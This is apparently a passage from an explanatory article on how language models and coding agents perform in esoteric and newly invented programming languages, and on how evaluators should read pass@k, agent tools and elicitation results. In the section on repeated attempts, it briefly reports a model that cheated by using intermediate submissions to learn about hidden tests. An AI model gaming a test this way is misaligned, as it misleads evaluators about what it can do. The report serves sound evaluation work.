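Three months later, almost all of these failures had disappeared. Sharma and colleagues gave the same 80 problems to six coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them edit files and run commands. They used four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80:

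| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4, which had failed all 640 of its single attempts in Whitespace, solved every problem in that language and 319 of 320 overall. That leaves almost no room for newer models to do better on this test. Over three separate sessions, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems.

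The agents worked under very different conditions from the models in EsoLang-Bench:

- They could run a program as often as they liked, on inputs they made up, before submitting it.
- They could submit three programs per problem for scoring. They learned how many of the six hidden tests had passed, but not what the tests were.
- They worked through all 80 problems in one session per language and kept their files, so code from one problem was available for the next.

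Both studies described the language in the prompt. The agents received a short reference card with common patterns and pitfalls, such as that a Brainfuck program reads the digit 5 as its character code, 53.

More attempts can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also limited the number of local runs per problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30. Opus 4.6 improved as the limit rose, but Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom even with no limit. With a limit of 30, the largest group of Brainfuck problems that Opus solved took three runs or fewer. Opus also solved more of the first 20 Brainfuck problems than Sonnet 4.6 did, and used fewer output tokens.

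### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often didn't write Brainfuck directly. They used metaprogramming, generating it with a Python program.

Opus 4.6 began by writing Brainfuck by hand. Its programs for the first three problems, such as printing "Hello World", were between 5 and 115 characters long, and all passed. The fourth problem was to add two integers. This is hard in Brainfuck because the numbers are read as characters, a memory cell can hold only values from 0 to 255, and the numbers may be negative or add up to 1,000. Opus's handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python library for generating Brainfuck, and the resulting program of 24,500 characters passed all six tests.

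Much of the difficulty in Brainfuck is keeping track of which memory cell the program is pointing at. The commands `>` and `<` move one cell to the right or left, and `+` adds one to the current cell. A simplified version of the agents' approach looks like this:

```python
class Brainfuck:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code = ""
        self.position = 0

    def move_to(self, cell):
        distance = cell - self.position
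        self.code += ">" * distance + "<" * -distance
        self.position = cell

    def add(self, cell, amount):
        self.move_to(cell)
        self.code += "+" * amount
```

Calling `add(3, 2)` and then `add(1, 4)` produces `>>>++<<++++`. Python counts the steps between cells, so the model doesn't have to. To use cell 5 instead of cell 3, the model changes one number and generates the program again. Someone editing the Brainfuck by hand would have to correct every movement that depended on the old position.

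Opus's real library could also copy cells, reserve a group of cells for a number's digits and sign, and run a piece of code only if a cell wasn't zero. Opus reused the library for later problems. In a separate session with looser rules, it planned to compute the least common multiple of two numbers using routines it had already built for multiplication and the greatest common divisor.

The generator greatly improves the chance of success. If a model got each character right 99.9% of the time, independently, it would write a particular 24,500-character Brainfuck program for adding two integers correctly about once in 44 billion attempts. The real chance of success is higher, because shorter programs can do the same thing. The Python library is far shorter, and its routine for copying a cell, once correct, works every time it is used.

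Before the first Whitespace problem, Opus wrote a generator, an 84-line Python program that turned readable commands such as `push` and `add` into spaces, tabs and line breaks. The generator also avoided the visible text that models had kept adding to their single answers.

### Banning the generator

To measure how much the generators mattered, the researchers told Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to write the target language directly. They also tried generators in JavaScript and Rust. The results in Brainfuck, out of 80, were:

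| Method | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| No generator | 27 | 29 |

The benefit isn't specific to Python. Any language the agent knows well seems to work, although Opus did somewhat worse with Rust.

The generators may have mattered less than the drop suggests. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line, which also prevented them from using Python scripts to check expected outputs or prepare tests.

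GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems by writing Brainfuck directly, without a generator. It had solved at most five when it could only answer and revise. Only 20 of the problems are in the Easy tier, so at least nine of the 29 were harder than anything a model had solved in the original benchmark. GPT-5.4 can therefore write some fairly difficult Brainfuck programs itself when it can test them and build on earlier solutions. The low-probability explanation fits these problems well, because the model's weights were the same in both studies and nobody showed it the answers.

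The evidence on Whitespace is contradictory. Sharma and colleagues write on their project page that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare because the agents already solved those problems without a generator. But in the paper's appendix, they describe the strong agents building a Whitespace generator before the first problem, and warn that ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt Whitespace programs. If the project page is right, the agents could write Whitespace directly under these conditions, and the 640 failures came from the way the first study asked for answers. If the appendix is right, most of the success in Whitespace may be due to the generator.

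### Advice and code from a stronger agent

The weaker agents might have failed only because they didn't think of writing a generator. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving them written advice based on Opus's successful session. The advice was to write a generator, store numbers as separate digits and fix bugs in the generator rather than in the Brainfuck code. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of helper code, which contained no solutions to the problems.

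| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the library, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. The advice alone did almost nothing. The agents usually tried to follow it, but their generators produced faulty code, or they skipped unusual cases when testing, or they went back to patching the Brainfuck by hand. (The advice may also have misled them slightly, since it referred to a single scored submission when the protocol allowed three.)

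The researchers conclude that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini mainly lacked the code to carry out the idea, not the idea itself. That seems right for Brainfuck, where the library handled memory cells and decimal arithmetic. Befunge-98 is more puzzling, because the library there was only a simulator and the agents could already run programs as often as they wanted. Perhaps the simulator helped because the agents could read its source code to check the language's rules, or use it to test many inputs at once.

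The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 can't build such a library. The model solved exactly 12 Brainfuck problems in each of three sessions, so it probably never built a good one, but three failures are weak evidence of inability. If 60% of sessions produced a working library, all three would still fail about 6% of the time. Running 20 or 30 sessions would be expensive, but it would apply repeated sampling to whole sessions instead of single programs.

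Haiku 4.5 is a better candidate for missing ability. It stayed near the bottom in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 even with advice, working code and unlimited test runs. It scored 65 out of 80 in Whitespace, which shows that it could use the tools, so its difficulty was with something more specific to the other languages.

### Learning a language from its manual

Brainfuck's rules fit on one page, but a practical language's manual and standard library may be too long to include in every prompt, so the model has to find the parts it needs. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024.

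They translated 155 HumanEval problems into Cangjie and compared four levels of help. A model could answer from memory, search the manual once, search it up to five times, or work as an agent. Within 15 steps, the agent could browse and search the manual, look up types, run pieces of code and check its program against a set of public tests. They scored the programs on a separate set of private tests.

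| Help | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| One search | 40.0% | 46.5% | 59.4% |
| Up to five searches | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| Agent | 63.2% | 73.5% | 81.9% |

A single search of the manual raised Qwen3-Max's score by 39 points, so its low score without help came largely from missing facts about Cangjie. Sonnet 4.5 needed the manual less, presumably because its training data included some Cangjie.

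When Shen and colleagues stopped the Qwen3-Max agent from running code or checking it against the public tests, its score fell from 73% to 53.5%, about the same as with five searches. They take this to mean that a model can't master a language just by reading about it. But the restriction also kept the agent from trying again after a failed test. A fairer comparison would let the model write several programs after its searches and keep one that passed the public tests. If that also reached 73%, the benefit would come from extra attempts rather than from what the model learned by running code.

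Retrieved documentation helped far less in the Gleam experiments described earlier. The Cangjie problems were easier and the models newer and larger, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller improvements. It covers 18 specialized languages, including Verilog for hardware design and Cypher for searching graph databases. Seven models, not including the leading closed ones, produced valid syntax 31% of the time and a correct result 12% of the time. Changing the prompt helped in some languages but not in others. On a subset of five languages, the best method combined retrieval with refinement of the program and added 16 points on average. The choice of language explained 77% of the variation in scores, and the choice of model explained 8%. Scores tended to be lower for languages that demanded more specialized knowledge, which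 again suggests that missing facts were part of the problem.

Researchers don't agree on which kind of help works best for rare languages. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025), a workshop paper from Microsoft, found that letting models call tools helped more in rare languages than in common ones, while retrieval and agent workflows worked better in common languages. In Cangjie, however, both retrieval and an agent workflow helped a great deal.

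### Whether the tools are part of the ability

Sharma and colleagues count the tools as part of what they are testing. Programmers use models inside systems that can edit and run code, so a score without those tools measures a product that few people use. Sharma and colleagues compare tool use to the idea in cognitive science that people think partly with notes and instruments outside their heads, but only as a label for the behavior they observed. They see the important ability as building and debugging something that works under the language's rules, which GPT-5.4 did without anyone suggesting a generator.

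EsoLang-Bench tested whether a model's problem-solving skill carries over to an unfamiliar language. One can object that a generator avoids this test, because it lets the model do most of its work in Python, the language it knows best. A high score may then mainly reflect the model's skill in Python.

The comparison slightly understates what GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 can do, because they wrote the translation app themselves. To write a routine that copies a cell, for example, they had to produce the right Brainfuck commands in the right order. But each routine is only a few dozen characters long, and the model can test it before using it. The app therefore shows that the models can write short pieces of Brainfuck correctly, but it is much weaker evidence that they give enough probability to a complete correct program.

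This supports the idea that many of the failures in writing Brainfuck directly came from small slips that added up. If the models had lacked some essential piece of Brainfuck, their generators would have lacked it too.

The limit that Sharma and Chopra found therefore didn't apply to the whole system, so the later study is a better guide to what a coding agent can do in these languages. The earlier estimate still holds for the model itself, because solving 80 Whitespace problems with tools doesn't change GPT-5.4's chance of writing a correct program in a single answer from the original prompt.

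That chance might be higher with a better prompt. Researchers could easily test this by giving a fresh copy of GPT-5.4, without tools, some of the notes and working programs from its Whitespace session in the agent study, and asking for direct answers to the remaining problems. If it solved a good share of them, the original prompt would have caused the earlier failures. If it still solved none in several hundred attempts at each, the success in Whitespace would have depended on the tools.

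## Whether the algorithm or the code is wrong

Failed programs can also help explain why a model fails. In the PyLang program that counts pairs of numbers, a `for` loop would break the grammar, so the program would never run. Comparing only neighboring numbers would be a mistake in the algorithm. Leaving out `right = right + 1` would keep the program from stopping even though the algorithm is sound, so the mistake would be in the code.

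An interpreter catches syntax errors, and tests catch wrong output. But a failed test doesn't show whether the algorithm is wrong or the code implementing it has a bug, so a person or another model has to read the program. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues used a model for this. They argue that models mainly lack implementation fidelity in PyLang, their term for turning a correctly chosen algorithm into working code in a given language.

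### Comparing programs in two languages

Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether a model's PyLang and Python programs for the same problem used the same algorithm. To check its judgments, three people labeled 50 pairs by hand, and Claude agreed with the majority on 47 of them (94%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could be from about 83% to 99%. The paper doesn't identify which models wrote the 50 pairs, so Claude may be less accurate on the messier programs of small models.

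Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same algorithm in Python and PyLang in 78.6% of the pairs that the judge could classify. The figure was 80.2% for Python and Java, and 79.9% for Python and C++. The algorithms therefore differ in about a fifth of the pairs even between languages the model handles well, and only slightly more often between Python and PyLang.

When the prompt contained the interpreter but no code snippets, Sonnet 4.5 still used the same algorithm in 75% of the pairs, although it solved only 16.5% of the problems. The better prompts described earlier more than tripled the number of working programs but barely changed which algorithms the model chose.

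With the best prompt, Sonnet 4.5 solved 112 problems in Python that it failed in PyLang, and only eight the other way round. The researchers sorted these 112 "gap" problems by cause. In 84 of them (75%), the model used the same algorithm and failed for a reason connected with the language:

- 38 programs ran but gave a wrong answer, for example because they misread the input or a loop ran once too often.
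- 21 used double indexing, such as `grid[2][3]`.
- 12 printed nothing.
- 13 had other faults, such as unsupported keywords or running too slowly.

The 84 language failures are 75% of the 112 problems that Sonnet 4.5 solved in Python but failed in PyLang. The paper's introduction describes them as 75% of failures, but that leaves out 36 problems that the model failed in both languages. With those included, the model failed 148 PyLang problems, and the language failures are 57% of them.

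### Different algorithms in the fine-tuned models

The breakdown looks quite different for the fine-tuned Qwen3 models:

| | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in Python but not in PyLang | 146 | 112 | 90 | 98 | 83 |
| Same algorithm, language failure | 117 (80%) | 84 (75%) | 36 (40%) | 26 (27%) | 42 (51%) |
| Different algorithm | 17 (12%) | 18 (16%) | 43 (48%) | 57 (58%) | 25 (30%) |
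| Unclear | 12 (8%) | 10 (9%) | 11 (12%) | 15 (15%) | 16 (19%) |

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the gap is not algorithmic, but their evidence comes from the commercial models. In the 32B and 8B models, different algorithms account for more of the gap than language failures do. They write in the main text that the fine-tuned models fail mainly by using the right algorithm but producing the wrong output, although such failures make up only 13% to 24% of those models' gap. In the appendix, they write that the 32B and 8B models mostly fail with a different algorithm, which matches the table.

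Among the pairs the judge could classify, the PyLang and Python programs used the same algorithm 51% of the time for the 32B model, 38% for the 8B model and 35% for the 4B model. The researchers suggest that a fine-tuned model switches to another approach when the code becomes difficult to write. They point out that agreement rises to 73–86% on problems where both programs are correct. But those problems are probably easier, and easy problems often have one obvious solution.

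Qwen3 also lacks a baseline. For Sonnet 4.5, the comparisons with Java and C++ show how often its algorithm varies even without PyLang. Qwen3 has no such comparison, and its two programs come from two separately trained copies of the model. If two Python programs from the same copy used the same algorithm only half the time, much of the disagreement would have nothing to do with PyLang.

A different algorithm isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose a problem asks for the third-largest number in a list. The Python program might sort the list, while the PyLang program, with no sorting function available, might find the largest remaining number three times. Both algorithms work. If the PyLang program fails because of a bug in a loop, the breakdown still counts it as an algorithmic failure.

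The results for the fine-tuned models don't support the claim that they have a working algorithm but can't write it in PyLang, but they don't rule it out either. Researchers could test the claim by describing the Python copy's successful algorithm to the PyLang copy and asking it for code, a step the multi-task models have already practiced. If a model then solved most of its gap problems, the obstacle was choosing an algorithm, and if it still failed, the obstacle was writing the code.

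Some of the gap is probably chance. The published totals imply that the 8B model's PyLang copy solved about 32 problems that its Python copy failed, although PyLang is the harder language. If chance explains many of those successes, it probably also explains some of the 98 problems that only the Python copy solved. Several attempts at each problem in both languages would show which differences are stable.

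### Problems that need Python's built-in functions

The researchers also had a model sort the test problems by how much their Python solutions rely on built-in functions that PyLang lacks, such as `sorted()` and `int()`. The fine-tuned models scored 35 to 39 points lower in PyLang than in Python on the 31 problems that rely most on these functions, and 12 to 17 points lower on the 238 that rely on them least. This suggests that much of the difficulty, at least for the fine-tuned models, is in writing the missing functions. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 26 to 35 points in every group, perhaps because its prompt supplied some of these functions.

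Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues treat the gap on the least dependent problems as a purer measure of implementation fidelity because they assume the two languages offer roughly the same tools for these problems. But at least 137 of the 238 problems come from Codeforces, where every PyLang solution needs the long input-reading code described earlier, so the missing functions probably affect this group too.

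### Programs that never run and programs that print the wrong answer

Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures in EsoLang-Bench into programs that the interpreter rejects, that crash or that print the wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, the interpreter rejected 70% to 100% of attempts. In Shakespeare, for instance, characters spoke before the play had introduced them. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter rejected only 15% to 20%, while 35% to 60% ran and printed the wrong output. Other models showed much the same pattern.

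The researchers attribute the difference to scarcity. They say models fail at grammar in the rarest languages and at translating the algorithm in the others. The repository counts don't quite fit this explanation, because Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98. The grammars also differ in how many programs they reject. Brainfuck ignores every character except its eight commands and only requires that square brackets match. Most English sentences are valid Brainfuck programs, so a low rate of grammar errors in Brainfuck is weak evidence that a model has learned the language.

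Wrong output doesn't show whether the algorithm or the code was at fault. Sharma and Chopra write that the model "implements the wrong algorithm", but also that it usually recognizes the general approach and translates it badly. One of their examples is a model's first attempt to add two integers in Brainfuck:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

This program reads two characters, adds their codes and prints the result as a single character. The loop adds correctly, but the program handles the input wrongly. If the input is `5 7`, the second character is the space, so the program never reads the 7. The study doesn't count how many failures were of this kind.

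A program that doesn't parse may still contain a sound algorithm, as many of Sonnet 4.5's broken PyLang programs apparently did. Applying the PyLang judge to the rejected Shakespeare or Gleam programs would show whether they do too.

### Habits carried over from a familiar language

Some of these mistakes carry over from languages in which the model writes code well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, isolated this effect with ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. For example, `"qrstu"[4]` is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. ThonPy programs need no extra routines and are about as long as Python programs, so code length doesn't complicate these results as it does the PyLang results.

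On the 53 HumanEval problems where the change matters, GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 82.5% in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. It correctly answered 78% of simple questions about the new rule, such as the value of `"qrstu"[4]`, and 91% when told to reason step by step. It could usually apply the rule when that was the whole task, but often didn't when writing a longer program.

With ten attempts, GPT-4 solved 64.9% of the ThonPy problems. If it had had a 40.5% chance on every problem, ten attempts would have solved more than 99%. More sampling therefore overcame the habit on some problems, while on roughly a third of them GPT-4 failed almost every time. (The comparison is approximate, because the researchers used a higher temperature for the ten attempts.)

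Examples can weaken such habits. In the same study, GPT-4's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers in base 9 rose from 39% to 88% when the prompt included 16 worked examples.

Models newer than GPT-4 have made similar mistakes. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes o3-mini using the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of a language for mathematical proofs, when the prompt asked for Lean 4. Gemma-3 27B used ordinary array indexing in Triton, a language for graphics processors that doesn't allow it, while o1 and o3 avoided the error.

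Other studies test whether models can follow unfamiliar rules when reading code. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language. The rules helped several models when symbols kept their usual meanings, but performance fell sharply when those meanings changed.

A model may struggle with unfamiliar program structure as well as unfamiliar symbols. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) replaced familiar symbols with invented ones. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B still got 78% of the human-written programs right, but only 23% of those generated by a fuzzer, a tool that produces test programs automatically. The generated programs may just be harder, though.

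In PyLang, the clearest carried-over habit is double indexing. It accounts for 61 of Sonnet 4's 146 gap problems and 21 of Sonnet 4.5's 112, even though the prompt forbade it and showed what to write instead. Training on 2,250 solutions apparently removed the habit, which accounts for at most one gap problem in each fine-tuned model.

The paper is somewhat inconsistent about double indexing. It includes a routine that reads digits with `lines[0][j]`, which is also double indexing, and reports that this routine appears in virtually every Codeforces solution from the fine-tuned models. Perhaps the interpreter accepts this form for a character in a stored string but not for a number in a nested array.

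### Similar representations with different results

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also compared the internal representations of the original Qwen3 8B model, the PyLang copy and the Python copy on programs for 60 test problems, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA).

At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers. CKA measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way, so that inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. In its simplest form, it is:

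CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two models' numbers, with one row per input and each column averaging zero. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the arrangements differ at most by rotation and scaling, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Training changed the PyLang and Python copies considerably, and in much the same way. Their similarity to each other, measured by CKA, was between 0.968 and 1 at every layer reported. In the last of these layers it was 0.990, while their similarity to the original model was 0.631 and 0.661.

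The researchers take this as a sign that both copies contain the same knowledge and differ in what they can express. But both copies started from the same model and trained on the same 2,250 problems for the same number of steps, which could make them similar even if they share no knowledge of how to solve the test problems. The researchers acknowledge that CKA doesn't guarantee equal function, but argue that the judge's results also suggest similar problem-solving strategies. For these two copies, however, the judge found the same algorithm in only 38% of the pairs.

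A small difference in representation can also have a large effect on the output. Suppose each model represents its input with 100 independent features of equal size, and the two models share 99 of them, so their CKA is 0.99. If the remaining feature determines whether a loop begins with `while` or `for`, only one model writes valid PyLang. The two 8B copies had highly similar representations, but the Python copy solved far more problems in its language than the PyLang copy did in its own, so high similarity doesn't imply equal ability.

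Activation patching would be a more direct test. Researchers would insert internal activity from the Python copy into the PyLang copy while the PyLang copy writes a program. If its programs then worked more often, the inserted activity would contain something the PyLang copy lacked.

The other internal evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. The original model had a perplexity of 1.50 on the PyLang copy's programs and 2.64 on the Python copy's programs. It therefore predicted the PyLang programs better, although it solved none of the test problems in PyLang and about half in Python. The PyLang programs were probably easier to predict because they contain long, repetitive passages for reading input, which are easy to continue once they have begun.

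Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a program, so it can stay low even when the model gives a crucial token very little probability. In a 300-token program with a perplexity of 1.10, lowering one token's probability from 90% to 1% makes the whole program 90 times less likely but raises the perplexity only to 1.12. The researchers also averaged over all the programs the models wrote, including wrong ones.

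Neither measure gives the correct-program probability p. CKA doesn't involve the probability of any program, and perplexity describes the programs a model wrote, whether or not they work.

### One-off slips and repeated mistakes

In 38 programs, Sonnet 4.5 used the right algorithm but produced the wrong output. These failures fit the low-probability explanation if the bugs are one-off slips, the kind that add up in long programs. Repeated sampling would then probably produce some programs without those slips.

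Double indexing fits the missing-ability explanation if the model uses it in every attempt at a problem. But the PyLang breakdown covers only one program per problem, so it doesn't show whether a mistake would recur. A model that uses double indexing in half its attempts has a 97% chance of writing at least one program without it in five attempts.

Researchers could draw 20 attempts at each gap problem and record what went wrong in each. If the attempts failed in many different places, drawing more would be worthwhile. If all 20 used double indexing, the model's chance of avoiding it on that problem would probably be below 14%. The model could still succeed occasionally, so they would need a few hundred attempts to rule out the low-probability explanation for most practical purposes.

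Researchers could also correct the forbidden construct automatically and rerun the programs. If a program passed after `grid[2][3]` was split into two permitted steps, that construct would have been its only fault. The model's failure would then be systematic but shallow, and a small conversion tool would fix it without further training.

Other programs would probably still fail, because a forbidden construct can hide further bugs. Between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number of gap problems with double indexing fell by 40, but the gap shrank by only 34 problems. Between the same two models, the number of programs that used the right algorithm but gave the wrong answer rose from 26 to 38.

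## When the distinction changes an evaluation

An evaluator who finds that a model fails in an unfamiliar language doesn't always need to know why. It depends on the question:

| What the evaluator wants to know | What to measure | Does the cause of failure matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first answer work for a user who can't test it? | pass@1, with the product's own prompt and settings | Only to someone who wants to improve the product |
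| Can a user with a reliable checker get a working program? | pass@k, for as many attempts as the user can afford | Yes, because more attempts help only if some of them succeed |
| Is it worth adapting the model to this language? | The score on new problems after a modest amount of training | Yes, because it affects what training material to prepare |
| What could a determined person do with the model? | The best result with tools, training and many attempts, within a stated budget | Yes, because an ability the model already has may be cheap to bring out |

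For an autocomplete tool, only pass@1 counts. If the first suggestion is right 2% of the time, programmers will turn the tool off, whether the other 98% contain small slips or show that the model doesn't know the language.

The cause of a failure also matters little to a company choosing between finished products, but the company does need to test them in the programming language it uses. The six agents that Sharma and colleagues tested scored within seven points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from Python projects. Across the four esoteric languages, their average scores ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 did better than GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-bench Verified (76.8% to 73.0%) but solved about a third as many of the esoteric problems.

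### A 2% chance of success

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It needs about 114 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success, since solving 1 − 0.98ᵏ = 0.9 gives k = log 0.1 / log 0.98. An evaluator who draws only eight attempts will see no successes 85% of the time.

With a reliable checker, 114 attempts are affordable. Software can stop at the first program that passes, so it will need about 45 attempts on average, counting the cases where all 114 fail. At 10 cents per attempt, that comes to about $4.50.

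Without a checker, the user has 114 programs, of which about two work. Picking one at random gives a 2% chance of success, no better than a single attempt. If a programmer checks the programs by hand, at ten minutes each, and stops at the first that works, the search will take seven and a half hours on average, which is probably enough time to write the program themselves.

Many real checkers are somewhere in between. Suppose the tests pass every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, about two correct programs and one wrong one will pass, so the first program to pass has a 67% chance of being correct. If the tests pass 5% of wrong programs, that chance falls to 29%. Drawing more attempts doesn't raise it, because they contain the same mix of correct and wrong programs. For the first passing program to have a 95% chance of being correct, the tests must pass only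 about one wrong program in 1,000.

These figures also assume that 2% is the model's chance of solving this problem. If 2% is the average over a benchmark, there could be many problems that the model never solves.

Models can also exploit a checker. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of one hour means that a model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person an hour. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of its figures for this model robust. The model sometimes cheated by using its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. An evaluator who lets a model submit 114 programs and see the results should check for the same behavior.

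Feedback from a checker can help a model improve its later attempts. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a session (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and by nine points when they weren't.

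Even the nine-point gain depends on having a checker, because the researchers counted a session as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, because models that found a correct answer kept it. The score for the last answer is the relevant one for a user without a checker.

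### Deciding whether to adapt a model

A company that can fine-tune its own copy of a model wants to know how well the model would do afterward, which can be very different from its score before fine-tuning. In the PyLang study by Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning brought Qwen3 32B from 7.4% to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4. A company that can't send its code to an outside provider would have rejected a usable model if it had looked only at the 7.4% score.

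Knowing why the model fails helps the company decide what to prepare. It could start by drawing 100 attempts at each of 50 typical problems. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If it solves most of the problems at least once, reinforcement learning may be enough, and the company mainly needs good tests. The software from Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues makes this training fairly easy to set up for a new language.

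If most problems have no successful attempts, the company should probably have its programmers write some solutions first, or at least snippets for the most common routines. This is only a rule of thumb, since the Manufactoria model learned without seeing a solution to any of its training problems.

The company should keep some problems out of the training set and test the model on those. The test should include a few problems that need routines the training examples don't contain, since the company's programmers will eventually ask for something new.

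### Looking for the most a model can do

The cause of a failure matters more when evaluating dangerous abilities. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has. Teaching a model a new ability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

Evidence can come from anything between a single question and a long project with human help. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that evaluators need large samples only to measure average performance, whereas finding the upper limit requires enough resources to work around incidental failures. A single success shows that something is possible, but concluding that it isn't still requires many attempts.

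METR (2024) published example guidelines for finding the most a model can do. Evaluators should fine-tune the model at least enough that it follows instructions and uses tools well, and give it a command line and room to reason. They then fix the problems that come up on a set of practice tasks and run the model on a separate set of test tasks.

METR divides the remaining failures into three groups. "Spurious" failures have little to do with the model's underlying ability and have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Evaluators may correct these even during the final test, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix and count against the model. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks but may cause problems on others. Evaluators can correct these during the test or try to fix them beforehand.

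Double indexing in PyLang looks like a spurious failure. It is the same mistake each time, and an attentive person could spot it without understanding the problem. Counting Sonnet 4.5's 21 gap problems with double indexing as successes would raise its PyLang score from 58% to 64%. That may be too high, since some of the programs probably have other bugs.

The routine for reading numbers is harder to classify. METR counts missing knowledge as spurious if adding the same short text to every prompt would supply it. The PyLang snippets did this and raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 24 points. But METR also lists a lack of domain knowledge among the real failures, so two evaluators following the same guidelines could disagree about almost a quarter of the problems.

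METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It also suggested checking the procedure on a password-locked model, like those of Hofstätter and colleagues. On its evaluation resources page, METR estimates that a small, experienced team could finish the elicitation work within a month. It warns that the result could be too low if evaluators miss an easy fix, or too high if they excuse a real failure.

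*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends many of the same techniques, including giving a model tools, letting it revise its work, and generating several answers and choosing the best. The institute asks its researchers to record negative results as well as positive ones. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

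McFadyen and colleagues at the institute found that the benefit of a larger token budget varies greatly between tasks. On 12 problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added almost 12 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss part of the progress between generations. The researchers recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets.

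A task also counted as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five sessions. Excluding lucky successes this way is sensible for comparing models but too strict for ruling out a risk. A model with a 2% chance of success in each session would meet this standard only about 0.4% of the time.

### What the laboratories do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, including its evaluations of what each covered model can do. The main text of the policy doesn't specify how many attempts, what kind of fine-tuning or which tools these evaluations should use. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, and it relies on a strong overall argument instead. This leaves room for better methods, but outsiders can't tell from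 the policy alone whether the company tried hard enough to find out what a model can do.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques such as drawing several attempts and keeping the best (best-of-N) or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it was now tracking such gaps.

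The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The released model refused. A "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic trains without the usual refusals, tried but remained well below the necessary level. The second result is more useful for judging ability, because a refusal doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had tried.

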